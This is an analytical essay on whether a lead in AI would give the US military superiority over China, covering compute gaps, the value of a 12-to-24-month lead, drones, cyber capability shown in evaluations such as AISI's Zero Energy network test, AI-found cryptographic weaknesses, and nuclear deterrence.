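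Even in his September 2026 call for slower progress, Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the US and the world. Bauschard thinks Amodei asserts this more than he demonstrates it. Agreement from other company leaders does little to support the claim, because Hassabis, Smith and Altman can all want American or democratic leadership for reasons that would hold even if AI never decided a war. But their silence on military superiority is not evidence that AI couldn't provide it. Altman's remark about an imbalance of power suggests that he takes the possibility seriously, and he concluded from it that the US should seek an agreement with China.

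## How would a lead in AI become military superiority?

The steps by which better AI would win wars are spread across Amodei's essays and Anthropic's papers. More computing capacity produces better models, which speed up AI research, so a temporary lead may become a lasting one. The leading country then puts millions of copies of its models to work on weapons, intelligence, planning and drone production, and its forces start using the results before the other side can respond. If any step fails or takes too long, the country with the best AI could still gain little from it in a war.

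### One leading power or two

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through problems step by step. It did about as well as a recent OpenAI model, apparently at much lower cost, and Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%. Some observers concluded that export controls had failed, but Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the controls now mattered even more.

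His reply begins with the claim that spending more on training produces steadily better results. For example, he supposes that a model costing $1 million to train solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Better methods and hardware also keep lowering the cost of reaching a given level. His team estimated in 2020 that better algorithms alone cut this cost by a factor of 1.68 a year, and in 2025 he guessed that the total was about 4. Companies spend the savings on training smarter models, he argues, because such models are worth so much.

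By this reasoning, DeepSeek's low training cost fit the expected trend. Its base model nearly matched American models that were seven to ten months older. Amodei expected costs to have fallen by a factor of three or four in that time, and he thought DeepSeek's model was also worse by a factor of about two, so a training cost eight times lower would have been normal. But this time a Chinese company was the first to achieve the expected reduction.

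He thought AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027, and that building it would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. If China could get millions of chips, he argued, both it and the US would have such AI, and the world would be "bipolar". If China could not, the world would be "unipolar" for at least a while, and the US and its allies might turn a temporary lead into a durable one.

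Amodei did not expect the bipolar world to stay balanced. He wrote that even with equal AI, China could probably direct more talent, money and attention to military uses, and that its large industrial base could help it take a commanding lead. This is a good reason for a democracy to want more than parity. But it also implies that military power depends heavily on factories and political priorities, which would still matter if China were six months behind in AI.

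### How large is the gap in compute?

The US has far more computing capacity than China. Anthropic cites a projection that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and a later estimate from the research group Epoch AI agrees. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia roughly 6 million. Huawei's best chip has about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's, so the total computing power Huawei produces is roughly 25 times smaller. Somala and Bye think Huawei will probably remain about four years behind until 2030.

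Anthropic also cites a study's forecast that if the US tightened its restrictions, it would have about 11 times as much compute as China's whole AI sector. This forecast doesn't show how large the US advantage already is.

Individual sites show a similar gap. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) counts the cooling units in satellite photographs of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia to estimate how much heat they can remove, and from that how many chips the campus holds. It estimates the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, a 2022 chip that researchers use as a common unit. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much computing power. The estimate is rough, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000, but even the top of that range is about an eighth of Colossus 2.

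*In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) suggests that China's plentiful electricity could help it narrow the gap. Cheap power can offset the use of power-hungry chips but can't fix a chip shortage. Funding is also tighter in China. Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion over three years, while Microsoft spent roughly $80 billion in 2025 alone, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*.

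Chinese models are only months behind American ones, even though Chinese chips are four years behind. This counts against the claim that compute decides who leads. Anthropic says the gap in models is smaller because Chinese developers get around export controls by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and distilling American models.

China may be getting more computing capacity from rented foreign chips than from a full year of Huawei's production. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), foreign data centres will supply China with the equivalent of about 1 million H100s this year and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Huawei's 1.5 million chips, at half an H100 each, are equivalent to about 750,000 H100s. The situation in late 2026 fits neither of Amodei's descriptions, since China has access to many chips but is nowhere near parity.

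Smuggling is harder to measure. The think tank CNAS (2025) found that it was eroding the American lead. Amodei had argued that a country could hide $1 billion of illicit trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion. American prosecutors have since charged three people, including a co-founder of the server company Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, which is a lot for one case but well short of $10 billion.

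According to the technology commentator Michael Parekh, the US government and American AI companies moved against smuggling, renting and distillation simultaneously in November 2026. He describes the American lead as growing from between three and six months to nine months. If Anthropic is right that these practices keep Chinese developers close, the lead should keep growing over the next year or two. If Chinese developers stay close anyway, the reason is more likely to be their own skill and the speed at which ideas spread.

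None of these measures would stop a spy from stealing a finished model. If China stole one, it would have the leader's best system the same day, but it would still need chips to run millions of copies. So compute may be a better guide to how much AI a country can use than to how good its best model is.

### What is a 12-month lead worth?

Amodei guesses that training efficiency improves fourfold each year. If so, a developer with a one-year lead can train a given model for a quarter of what it costs the follower, or get four times as much out of the same budget. A two-year lead gives a 16-fold advantage, and a three-year lead gives a 64-fold advantage. The table also applies his illustrative coding scores, in which each tenfold increase in training spending adds 20 percentage points, to a follower whose model solves 40% of the tasks.

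| Lead | Efficiency advantage | Leader's score if the follower scores 40% | Who uses this figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2x | 46% | Near Anthropic's estimate of the present lead, "at least several months" |
| 12 months | 4x | 52% | Anthropic's target, lower end |
| 24 months | 16x | 64% | Anthropic's target, upper end |
| 36 months | 64x | 76% | Amodei's comparison of Marines and swordsmen |

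Amodei's comparison of Marines with swordsmen therefore assumes a much longer lead than Anthropic seeks through its policies. A three-year lead gives an efficiency advantage 4 times as large as the top of Anthropic's target range, 16 times as large as the bottom, and 32 times as large as a six-month lead.

Anthropic does not show how it arrived at its target of 12 to 24 months, but the same guess leads to a similar figure. If China had one-eleventh of America's compute and its stock of chips never grew, efficiency gains alone would let it match today's best American model in about 21 months. If its stock doubled every year, it would take about 14 months. The target is plausible if the restrictions work as well as the 11-fold forecast assumes.

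A 64-fold advantage would not make an army 64 times stronger, because the multiple measures the cost of training, and the scores in the table rise far more slowly. Test scores also don't reliably show how well a model does useful work. Amodei himself called comparisons of this kind a crude average that leaves out a lot of detail. DeepSeek's base model came close to the best American ones on some important tasks, but he thought his own company's model was still much better at real-world coding. A lead of a few months on tests may therefore be weak evidence of which country has the more useful AI.

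The effect of a lead could also be underestimated, because a small improvement in a model sometimes makes a large difference to what it can do. If a job has 50 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 98% of the time will finish the job about 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it will finish about 61% of the time. Gwern argues in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that small advantages in intelligence can have disproportionate effects, in response to those who think diminishing returns to computing power will keep AI weak. A modest lead could matter greatly in long operations that only the leader's models can complete.

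### Would the lead last?

A lead of a year is worth much more if it grows. Anthropic argues that it would, because finding better algorithms takes experiments that use a lot of computing power. The country with more chips discovers more improvements, and its better models then help with the next round of research. In January 2026, Amodei thought AI might be one to two years from building its successor without human help.

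But AI that speeds up research does not automatically lengthen a lead. Suppose one country is six months ahead when its AI becomes good enough to double the pace of its research. Over the next six months, it makes as much progress as it used to make in a year. Then the follower reaches the same point and doubles its own pace. The gap in ability between their models has doubled, but the follower is still six months behind.

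The lead grows if the follower has too few chips to speed up as much as the leader. If the follower's pace rises by only half, then two years after the leader's acceleration began it will be about ten and a half months behind, and after three years about thirteen and a half. This is the best argument for combining export controls with a lead in models. Still, the lead grows much more slowly than the phrase "runaway advantage" suggests, although it would grow faster if the pace kept rising with each generation of AI.

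New methods can also shorten a lead. OpenAI released a preview of its first reasoning model in September 2024, and DeepSeek had a comparable one four months later. Amodei called this a "crossover point" at which several companies could train good reasoning models, because the method was so new that even small amounts of money produced large gains. He expected the gaps between companies to reopen as costs rose. But each new method could give the follower another chance to catch up at low cost.

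How much research AI can do is still in dispute. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers, where it has improved rapidly, and its performance on open-ended tasks. They had leading AI agents write research papers, and expert reviewers rejected the papers. These are first results, and the researchers plan to repeat the tests regularly with improved models.

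Using many agents at once may make up for some of this weakness. Ten thousand agents working around the clock would do more than a century of work in four days. That would help most where a computer can check the results, as it can in much of AI research by testing whether a new training method improves a model's scores. Choices about which experiments should get scarce chips are harder to check, so the need for human judgement there may slow research for longer.

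### From better models to better weapons

Amodei wrote in June 2026 that a country of 100 million AI geniuses could divide up military work, with 10 million each on military strategy, making drones, weapons research, collecting and analysing intelligence, and general science.

In an essay the previous January, he wrote that powerful AI could design better drones, speed up their manufacture and make them harder to jam. Millions or billions of armed drones, each controlled by AI and coordinated by a still more powerful system, might form an "unbeatable army". AI could also give strategic advice, as a "virtual Bismarck", and compromise computer systems. If one country's military controlled the whole population of genius-level AIs, he argued, it would constantly outsmart countries that had nothing equivalent, as humans would outsmart mice in a war.

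This is a level 3 claim on the five-step scale, but it applies to China only if the gap grows enormously, because China already has AI that is months behind the best. The comparison with the mouse is a much better fit for the many countries with no advanced AI of their own. They would be in the weakest position whichever side led, unless an ally protected them.

Amodei answered the objection that countries would develop countermeasures by arguing that only comparably powerful AI could provide them, since the defender would need to match the quality and quantity of the attacker's drones. He may be right about some weapons, but a defender does not always have to match the attacker. In Ukraine, both armies have hung nets over roads to catch drones worth far more than the netting. A country a year behind could also copy a successful countermeasure, and its own AI would still be very capable.

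The best objection to the idea of an unbeatable army comes from Amodei himself. *Machines of Loving Grace* argues that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust" and that other things limit what it can achieve. Hiring more pilots does little for an air force that has run out of planes. He lists five kinds of limit, and although he was mainly thinking about science and medicine, each has a military counterpart:

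- The outside world moves at its own speed. Engineers have to build a missile and fly it to find out whether it works.
- Data may be missing. No amount of reasoning will reveal the position of a submarine that no sensor has detected.
- Some systems are too chaotic to predict, and a battle may be one of them.
- People impose limits, through laws, budgets and officers who don't trust a new weapon.
- Physical laws set others, such as how much energy a drone's battery can hold.

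Critics have made a similar argument about intelligence itself. The economics blog Noahpinion quotes a conjecture that becoming more intelligent is more like making a ball rounder than building a taller tower, with less to gain as the ball approaches a perfect sphere. A reader in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* made the opposite objection, that Amodei gave no reason for AI to stop near the level of the best humans.

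Amodei's position lies between these two. He thinks intelligence gradually gets around most obstacles, for instance by inventing a faster kind of experiment, so limits that are firm in the short run loosen later. The length of the lead is therefore crucial, because a country that is 12 to 24 months ahead has to gain its military advantage while, by his account, the obstacles are firmest.

Suppose a new missile normally takes five years to develop and field. Design takes one year, software takes another, and testing the missile, building the factory and training crews take three. If AI does the design and software 4 times faster, the total falls from 60 months to 42. At 16 times faster it falls to 37.5 months, and at 64 times to a little over 36, so most of the time saved comes from the first fourfold speedup. None of these programmes would finish within a 24-month lead. If AI could also halve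 the time for testing, construction and training, a 16-fold speedup in design and software would have the missile ready in 19.5 months, within the lead.

Drone production raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. China makes most of the world's small commercial drones and many of the parts that other manufacturers use. With a lead in AI, the US could design a better drone long before it had the factories to build millions of them. Robots might eventually solve this problem, but they would also have to be manufactured first.

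Amodei's estimate for science offers another way to check the comparison between Marines and medieval swordsmen. In 2024 he thought AI could speed up the most important biological discoveries at least tenfold. If weapons improved ten times faster than normal, a three-year lead would equal 30 years of ordinary progress, and a lead of 12 to 24 months would equal 10 to 20 years. Second World War Marines were about 500 years ahead of late medieval swordsmen. To open that gap in three years, AI would have to make military technology advance more than 150 times faster than it did over those centuries.

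A smaller gap can still decide a war. In 1991 an American-led coalition fought an Iraqi army that relied heavily on Soviet tanks designed decades earlier. American crews could see and hit those tanks at night from farther away than the Iraqis could shoot back, and after weeks of bombing the ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition also had better training and control of the air. So a lead worth 10 to 20 years could be enough for military superiority (level 2), if the leader turned it into equipment and trained forces.

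### How quickly could armed forces use it?

Anthropic argues that when a new model is better at choosing targets, finding software flaws or coordinating a swarm, a government can deploy it "in weeks, not years". It notes that China's army already buys commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate groups of unmanned vehicles.

This claim is believable for software that runs on equipment an army already has. A country with 100,000 drones could send all of them a better navigation program over a radio or internet link. Both sides in the war in Ukraine have had to change their drones and jammers repeatedly at short notice. Cyber operations depend even less on new hardware. The claim is much less believable for new ships, missiles or factories.

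In a footnote to his January 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that many of AI's effects on society could come a few years after powerful AI itself. Armed forces have some reasons to adopt AI faster than hospitals or companies, including secrecy, large budgets and fear of an enemy. But their size could slow them down, as could the risk that a mistake with a weapon kills their own people.

Kapoor and colleagues think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on progress in AI itself. Two of them argued earlier, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), that the use of AI lags far behind its invention where mistakes are dangerous. Their recent examples, such as drug trials and self-driving cars, are civilian, so they do not establish how a government would behave under threat of war.

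Military history gives their view some support. In 1940 France had about as many tanks as Germany, many of them with thicker armour and better guns. Germany grouped its tanks into fast-moving divisions, put radios in them, and defeated France in six weeks. A country that is behind in AI could likewise win by using it better, and Anthropic warns that China might make up for less intelligent models by adopting AI faster.

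The need for time also creates a conflict within Amodei's plan. In January 2026 he described the lead as a buffer that democracies could "spend" on developing powerful AI more carefully. But a country that uses nine months of a 12-month lead on safety has only three months left in which its forces have better AI than its rival's. It could avoid this trade-off only if its armed forces used existing models during those nine months, or if export controls held the rival back for longer.

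### Superiority in a limited war

Even clearly superior forces do not always achieve what their government wants. In most wars a government limits its aims, the weapons it will use and the losses it will accept. In 1991 the US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait but left Saddam Hussein in power. The US had much better technology than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan, but withdrew from both because its enemies were willing to fight for longer. AI might have helped American forces find more of those enemies, but it is less clear that it could have given the governments in Saigon and Kabul the support they lacked.

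The closest precedent for a short technological monopoly is the atomic bomb, which only the US had from 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949. During those four years the Soviet Union still tightened its hold on Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. American leaders had few bombs at first and little wish to start another world war, and Soviet leaders knew it. A lead in AI would be easier to use in a small dispute, where a government could use drones or intelligence but nobody would believe a nuclear threat.

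The value of a lead therefore depends on the war. Amodei often mentions the defence of Taiwan, where the democracies would aim to stop an invasion fleet from crossing about 100 miles of sea. That would take military superiority in one place for a few weeks. Better targeting and a large stock of cheap drones could be enough, and a lead of a year or two might provide the software, if someone had already built the drones. Forcing China to abandon its own AI programme or change its government would be a far larger task, against a nuclear-armed country with more factories than any other. It would take the decisive advantage of level 3, and neither Amodei nor Anthropic has published reasoning that shows a lead of 12 to 24 months would provide it.

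## What do the leaders say about cyber power, and what has been shown?

A lead in AI could turn into power faster in hacking than in any other area, because hacking needs so little new hardware. The public evidence is also strongest for hacking. In January 2026, Amodei made two claims about it that seem to conflict.

### Two claims and a footnote

The first is Amodei's hope that defenders who invest enough will keep up with AI-led attacks. In a later passage of *The Adolescence of Technology*, on government surveillance, he wrote that powerful AI could probably compromise "any computer system in the world". If defenders can keep up, it is hard to see why attackers would be able to compromise every system.

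He answers in footnote 30 that attack and defence may be evenly balanced when both sides have equally good AI, but he fears that if one country's AI is the best in the world, other countries will be unable to defend themselves. Similarly, in chess, White and Black have nearly equal chances between equally skilled players, but a grandmaster playing either colour will beat a beginner.

The two claims are therefore consistent, but only if greater skill keeps winning in computer security. In noughts and crosses, by contrast, anyone who has learned the game can force a draw against the best computer. Amodei's worry is a level 3 claim on the five-step scale, limited to cyberspace, and it holds only if security is more like chess.

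### Does the strongest AI always win?

Many break-ins exploit a mistake in a program. Once users install the maker's correction, known as a patch, no attacker can use that mistake against them, however good the attacker's AI is. Patching therefore gives some protection even to defenders with weaker AI.

An older model may not give a defender enough protection against an attacker with a newer one. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws. If the defender's model finds 900 of them and the attacker's finds the same 900 plus 50 more, the attacker still has 50 to choose from after the defender repairs the 900. Amodei's reasoning holds here if the newer model keeps finding flaws that the older one misses and a few of those flaws are enough to break in. It is weaker for a small program that rarely changes, because its flaws can run out.

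When the side leading in AI repairs widely used software, it also protects its rivals. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) noted in a speech that the Linux kernel, the core of a free operating system, received more than a thousand security fixes in one month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Chinese government offices run Kylin, an operating system built on Linux, and can install the same fixes.

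Some computers have no connection to an outside network, so an AI on the internet can't reach them directly. Stuxnet, a program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, still got into isolated computers at the plant, probably on a portable drive that someone carried in. Powerful AI might trick or bribe a person into doing the same, but the attack would then depend on that person as well as on the AI.

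The Idaho National Laboratory (INL), an American government laboratory, has concluded that trying to stay ahead of attackers by digital skill alone "has a ceiling". This supports Amodei's view of a contest fought purely in software, and is also a reason to put some protection outside software. For example, a mechanical pressure-relief valve will still work when an intruder controls the plant's computers. Armed forces can isolate some of their systems too, but drones, ships and satellites have to communicate.

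Defenders with older models are in a harder position. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measures the length of security tasks that a model can finish with 80% reliability, where length is the time a human expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that pace, a country with a six-month lead could automate tasks about 2.4 times as long as its rival could, rising to about 6 times with a 12-month lead and 34 times with a 24-month lead. Newer models have since exceeded the trend.

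But attackers rarely need the best model. In November 2026 the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, and that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Many attackers used cheap open models or illegally resold access. Frontier models that broke into real systems during tests in the summer also mostly used basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. Defenders could fix most of these weaknesses with an older model or no AI at all.

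The same evidence shows that hackers with weaker models still get into the networks of British organisations, which can buy some of the best American models. Even if footnote 30 is right that the leading country could break into everyone else's computers, its own hospitals and power companies might not be safe.

Amodei's more hopeful claim also has a problem. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, warned in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). A criminal loses little if an AI agent crashes the computer it is attacking, but a hospital can't let an agent make repairs that might shut down a ward. In June, the British government case study *When AI Leaves the Lab* described officials as still exploring how to apply frontier models safely to the government's own cyber defence. Attackers may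 therefore have the advantage even when both sides have access to the same AI.

Footnote 30's claim about "any computer system in the world" is most convincing for large, connected systems that change often, because new flaws keep appearing in them and their owners can't disconnect them. It is much less convincing for small, isolated systems, which the claim also covers.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

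The leaders' favourite evidence is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released to selected partners in April 2026. The partners belonged to Project Glasswing, a group of large technology and security companies that Anthropic formed to find and repair software flaws. According to INL, the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

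The best-known figures concern the Firefox browser. Anthropic says that, with access to the model, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in April than in all of 2025, and almost 20 times that year's monthly average. WiredGov's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence* reports that Mythos Preview helped find 271 flaws in Firefox. Nobody disclosed how serious those flaws were, although 14 of the 22 that an earlier Claude model found in the browser were high-severity.

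The repairs had military and intelligence value. A working method for exploiting an unknown browser flaw can sell for a few hundred thousand to several million dollars. RAND found in 2017 that such methods stayed useful for almost seven years on average. Mass repair could make many of them worthless within weeks, including any that American spies were using.

On the five-step scale, the Firefox figures support level 1, since AI helped a defender. In June, Amodei went further, saying that Mythos Preview had settled the question of whether AI had become a tool of "global and national strategic consequence". He pointed to the danger to banks, infrastructure and national security. A tool can have strategic consequences without giving its owner military superiority, so this claim doesn't go as far as footnote 30.

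Anthropic also says that if a Chinese laboratory had reached this level first, the Chinese government would have had first access to a system that finds flaws and combines them into attacks without human help, and could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure. It quotes a Chinese security analyst who wrote that China was still sharpening swords while the other side had mounted "a fully automatic Gatling gun".

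This is one of Anthropic's better arguments. Whoever finds a flaw first can choose whether to repair or exploit it. An American company chose to repair the flaws Mythos Preview found, while a government that wanted to spy might have exploited them. But the argument applies to every government, and it doesn't show how long a lead has to be. The head start is useful if defenders finish their repairs before attackers get a similar model.

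They may not have much time. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a small company network with weak defences. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second by May, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. If a Chinese company had been first, an American one might have caught up within weeks.

Open-weight models were further behind. They trailed by roughly four to seven months on AISI's tests in the summer, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. The gap was six to ten months in AISI's 2025 tests. AISI cautions that open models may take longer to match the recent jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

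### The network test of December 2026

AISI then built harder simulated networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates the office network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Unlike earlier networks, it contained no weak route for models to find. On 1 December, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had broken into it in every completed run without human help. The table's figures come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

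| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's best run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its networks before.

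Several conditions made the task easier. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally limit a model's help with hacking. A setup mistake gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI intended, as if an intruder already had a foothold, though the models had no login details. The network had automated protections, but no security team was watching it. It was also smaller than most company networks, with no cloud systems or real users, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Thesis9 notes that the small size left less to search but also less to attack. The models had no internet access, and AISI regards the results as a lower bound.

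Perfect scores from so few runs also leave some uncertainty. A model with a 78% success rate would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12 runs. That rate would be good enough for a criminal with many possible targets, but it might not be for a general with one chance.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failure may be the most important result for the case for a lead. OpenAI released Sol in July, only months before the two models that succeeded. On this one target, a few months of progress took models from never getting in to always getting in, although AISI thinks Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions. This is good evidence for the half of footnote 30 about attack. AISI did not test the half about defense, which is whether defenders using Sol could have kept the newer models out.

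In the autumn of 2026, a leading model still could not compromise some real products, but it was a very large improvement on an earlier one. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges on real software and hardware, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but none in the top category. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 14% of the easy challenges, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones.

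The NCSC responded to the Zero Energy results by advising organisations to expose less equipment to the internet and install patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Organisations can do both without owning a frontier model.

### A discovery that one government heard about first

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies explained that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The weaknesses do not affect the new "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics and which NIST, the US government's standards agency, approved to withstand quantum computers. The companies saw no immediate threat to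 the public.

Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about the encryption flaws first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. On 2 December, three American agencies announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. Like the companies, the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. In a separate notice the same day, the National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). The companies have not named the affected algorithms and will not publish their methods.

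Cryptography keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. The same few designs protect a huge number of systems, so a serious weakness in one could expose many targets at once. Replacing a design takes years because so many devices depend on it, and a new design doesn't protect messages that a spy has already copied. A government that learned of such a weakness a year before its rivals could keep reading their old messages long after they had learned of it too.

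It therefore matters that the American government learned of the weaknesses first. The NSA protects American government systems and also spies on foreign ones, so it had reasons both to repair the weaknesses and to use them. Nothing in the announcements suggests that it used them, but for a time other governments, including allies, had no way to guard against a danger that American officials knew about. This is the closest real case to the situation Amodei describes in footnote 30.

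It also shows how the weaker side can recover, since any country can adopt the post-quantum standards without an AI as good as the one that found the problem. The US government is urging everyone to switch faster, and both companies plan to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended.

The lead in this case may have been short. Two companies made the discoveries separately within months of each other, and a third could do the same. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) also reported the companies' warning that "American labs are not the only research labs". The warning suggests that they expect foreign developers to find such weaknesses too.

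### From breaking in to disabling an armed force

These results make it very plausible that a country with better AI would have an advantage in spying and attacking companies. Disabling an armed force would be much harder, partly because people would be trying to stop the attack. Nobody was watching Zero Energy, and a typical run by the faster model took more than 15 hours. An alert team might have noticed an intruder in that time and disconnected the affected machines. AISI's test therefore does not show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or cause lasting damage. Better AI may make intruders harder to detect, but defenders would also use AI to monitor the network.

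Military systems are also unfamiliar and hard to obtain. An attacker can have a model study a copy of Firefox for as long as they like before attacking a user, but would need a spy to obtain a copy of the software in a Chinese air-defence radar. Some of that software may be decades old and run on equipment that no civilian uses, and each weapon system would have to be studied separately.

Attackers usually solve that problem by breaking into networks long before a war. American agencies announced in early 2024 that Chinese hackers had kept access to some US infrastructure networks for at least five years. A country with worse AI but years of preparation could do more damage on the first day of a war than one with better AI and no access. AI should shorten the preparation, but it also helps defenders find intruders, and a routine update can close an entry point that took years to establish.

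Even a successful cyberattack may not disrupt its target for long enough to matter. An hour before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russian hackers disabled thousands of satellite modems, some of which the Ukrainian military relied on. Ukraine switched to other links, including Starlink terminals that arrived within days, and kept fighting. When hackers cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians in December 2015, engineers restored it within hours by operating switches by hand. A short disruption could still help an attacker who timed it to cover a brief operation, such as the first night of an air campaign, but the attacker would need forces ready to exploit it.

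Those forces would have to trust that the attack had worked. AISI could check afterwards whether a model had reached its goal. But in a war, a radar that goes silent may have stopped working, or its crew may have switched it off to wait for the attackers' aircraft. Commanders can't test the attack on the real radar beforehand to be sure, because a test could reveal the weakness and lead the enemy to fix it. A government with much better cyberweapons than its enemy might therefore still hesitate to risk its air force by relying on them.

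## Do the claims go as far as disarming a rival?

Amodei has warned that an autocracy with powerful AI might disable democracies' nuclear deterrents. This is a level 4 claim on the five-step scale, and he presents it as a possibility to guard against. Level 5 would be a call for democracies to use such an ability first. Amodei does not call for this in *The Adolescence of Technology*, nor does Anthropic in the policy aims it sets out in *2028*. It is harder to say whether the lead they want would give democracies that ability anyway.

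### The nuclear passage

Amodei discusses nuclear weapons because they are an obvious objection to his fear of conquest by AI-controlled drones. A country under attack from a drone swarm could threaten to reply with a nuclear strike. Amodei answers that he is "not totally sure" the threat would still work against a country of geniuses in a datacenter. He suggests three things an attacker might do with powerful AI:

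- find and strike the submarines that carry nuclear missiles;
- influence the people who operate nuclear weapons infrastructure;
- hack the satellites that detect missile launches.

He adds that an autocracy might take over a country with surveillance and propaganda alone, leaving no obvious moment for a nuclear response. He concedes that all of this may be infeasible and that the deterrent may hold, but he thinks the stakes are too high to rely on it.

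This is an argument from caution, so someone who sees only a 5% chance that AI could defeat a deterrent might still agree that a democracy should not take the risk. But Amodei does not estimate that chance or say how far ahead the attacker would have to be.

In footnote 33 he recommends that nuclear-armed democracies make their arsenals more secure, though he warns that nobody knows which defences would work against powerful AI. In *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, written for the American nuclear weapons laboratory Los Alamos, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) say this would be slow, because even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. They would rather prepare many different ways of retaliating, so that one discovery could not defeat them all, and they accept that this could start an arms race. As of November 2025 they knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine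 American military superiority.

In footnote 34, Amodei considers a country whose weapons would survive but whose leaders might not use them. He doubts that a democracy would start a nuclear war over a drone swarm, even if the swarm had a substantial chance of conquering the country. An attacker might therefore attack despite the threat of retaliation. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) give the example of Ukraine, which American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading because Americans had too little at stake to risk a Russian counterstrike. Goldstein and Salib think an America that lost the AI race would lose much of its power to intervene abroad but could still defend its own territory, provided its arsenal survived. Amodei's footnote is therefore more convincing about an attack on Taiwan than about an attack on the US.

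### Does the reasoning also apply to a democracy's lead?

Nothing in Amodei's list depends on whether a country is a democracy. If AI could help China find American submarines, equally good AI could help the US find Chinese ones. A Chinese official could also make Amodei's case for caution, writing that China's deterrent might survive an American lead in AI but that the stakes were too high to take the risk.

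The US might find the task easier. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy institute, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that the US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines between the 1960s and the 1980s. Those submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean, while American submarines sail directly into the Atlantic and Pacific. China also has far fewer nuclear weapons than the US, so an attacker would have fewer to find. But Chinese and Russian submarines tend to stay near home, where their own navies can protect them.

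Amodei does not draw this conclusion. He lists democracies among the actors that might misuse AI to seize power, but he worries that they would turn it on their own people. The safeguards he mentions, such as the Fourth Amendment and the law limiting the US Army's role in policing, protect Americans from their government but do not protect a foreign country's submarines.

Amodei could reply that democracies are less likely to attack. The years of American nuclear monopoly give this some support, since the US did not use its advantage to disarm the Soviet Union. But if a lead large enough to threaten a deterrent is dangerous in Beijing's hands because of what it would let China do, the predominance Amodei wants for the coalition would let the coalition do the same, and China would have to trust it not to.

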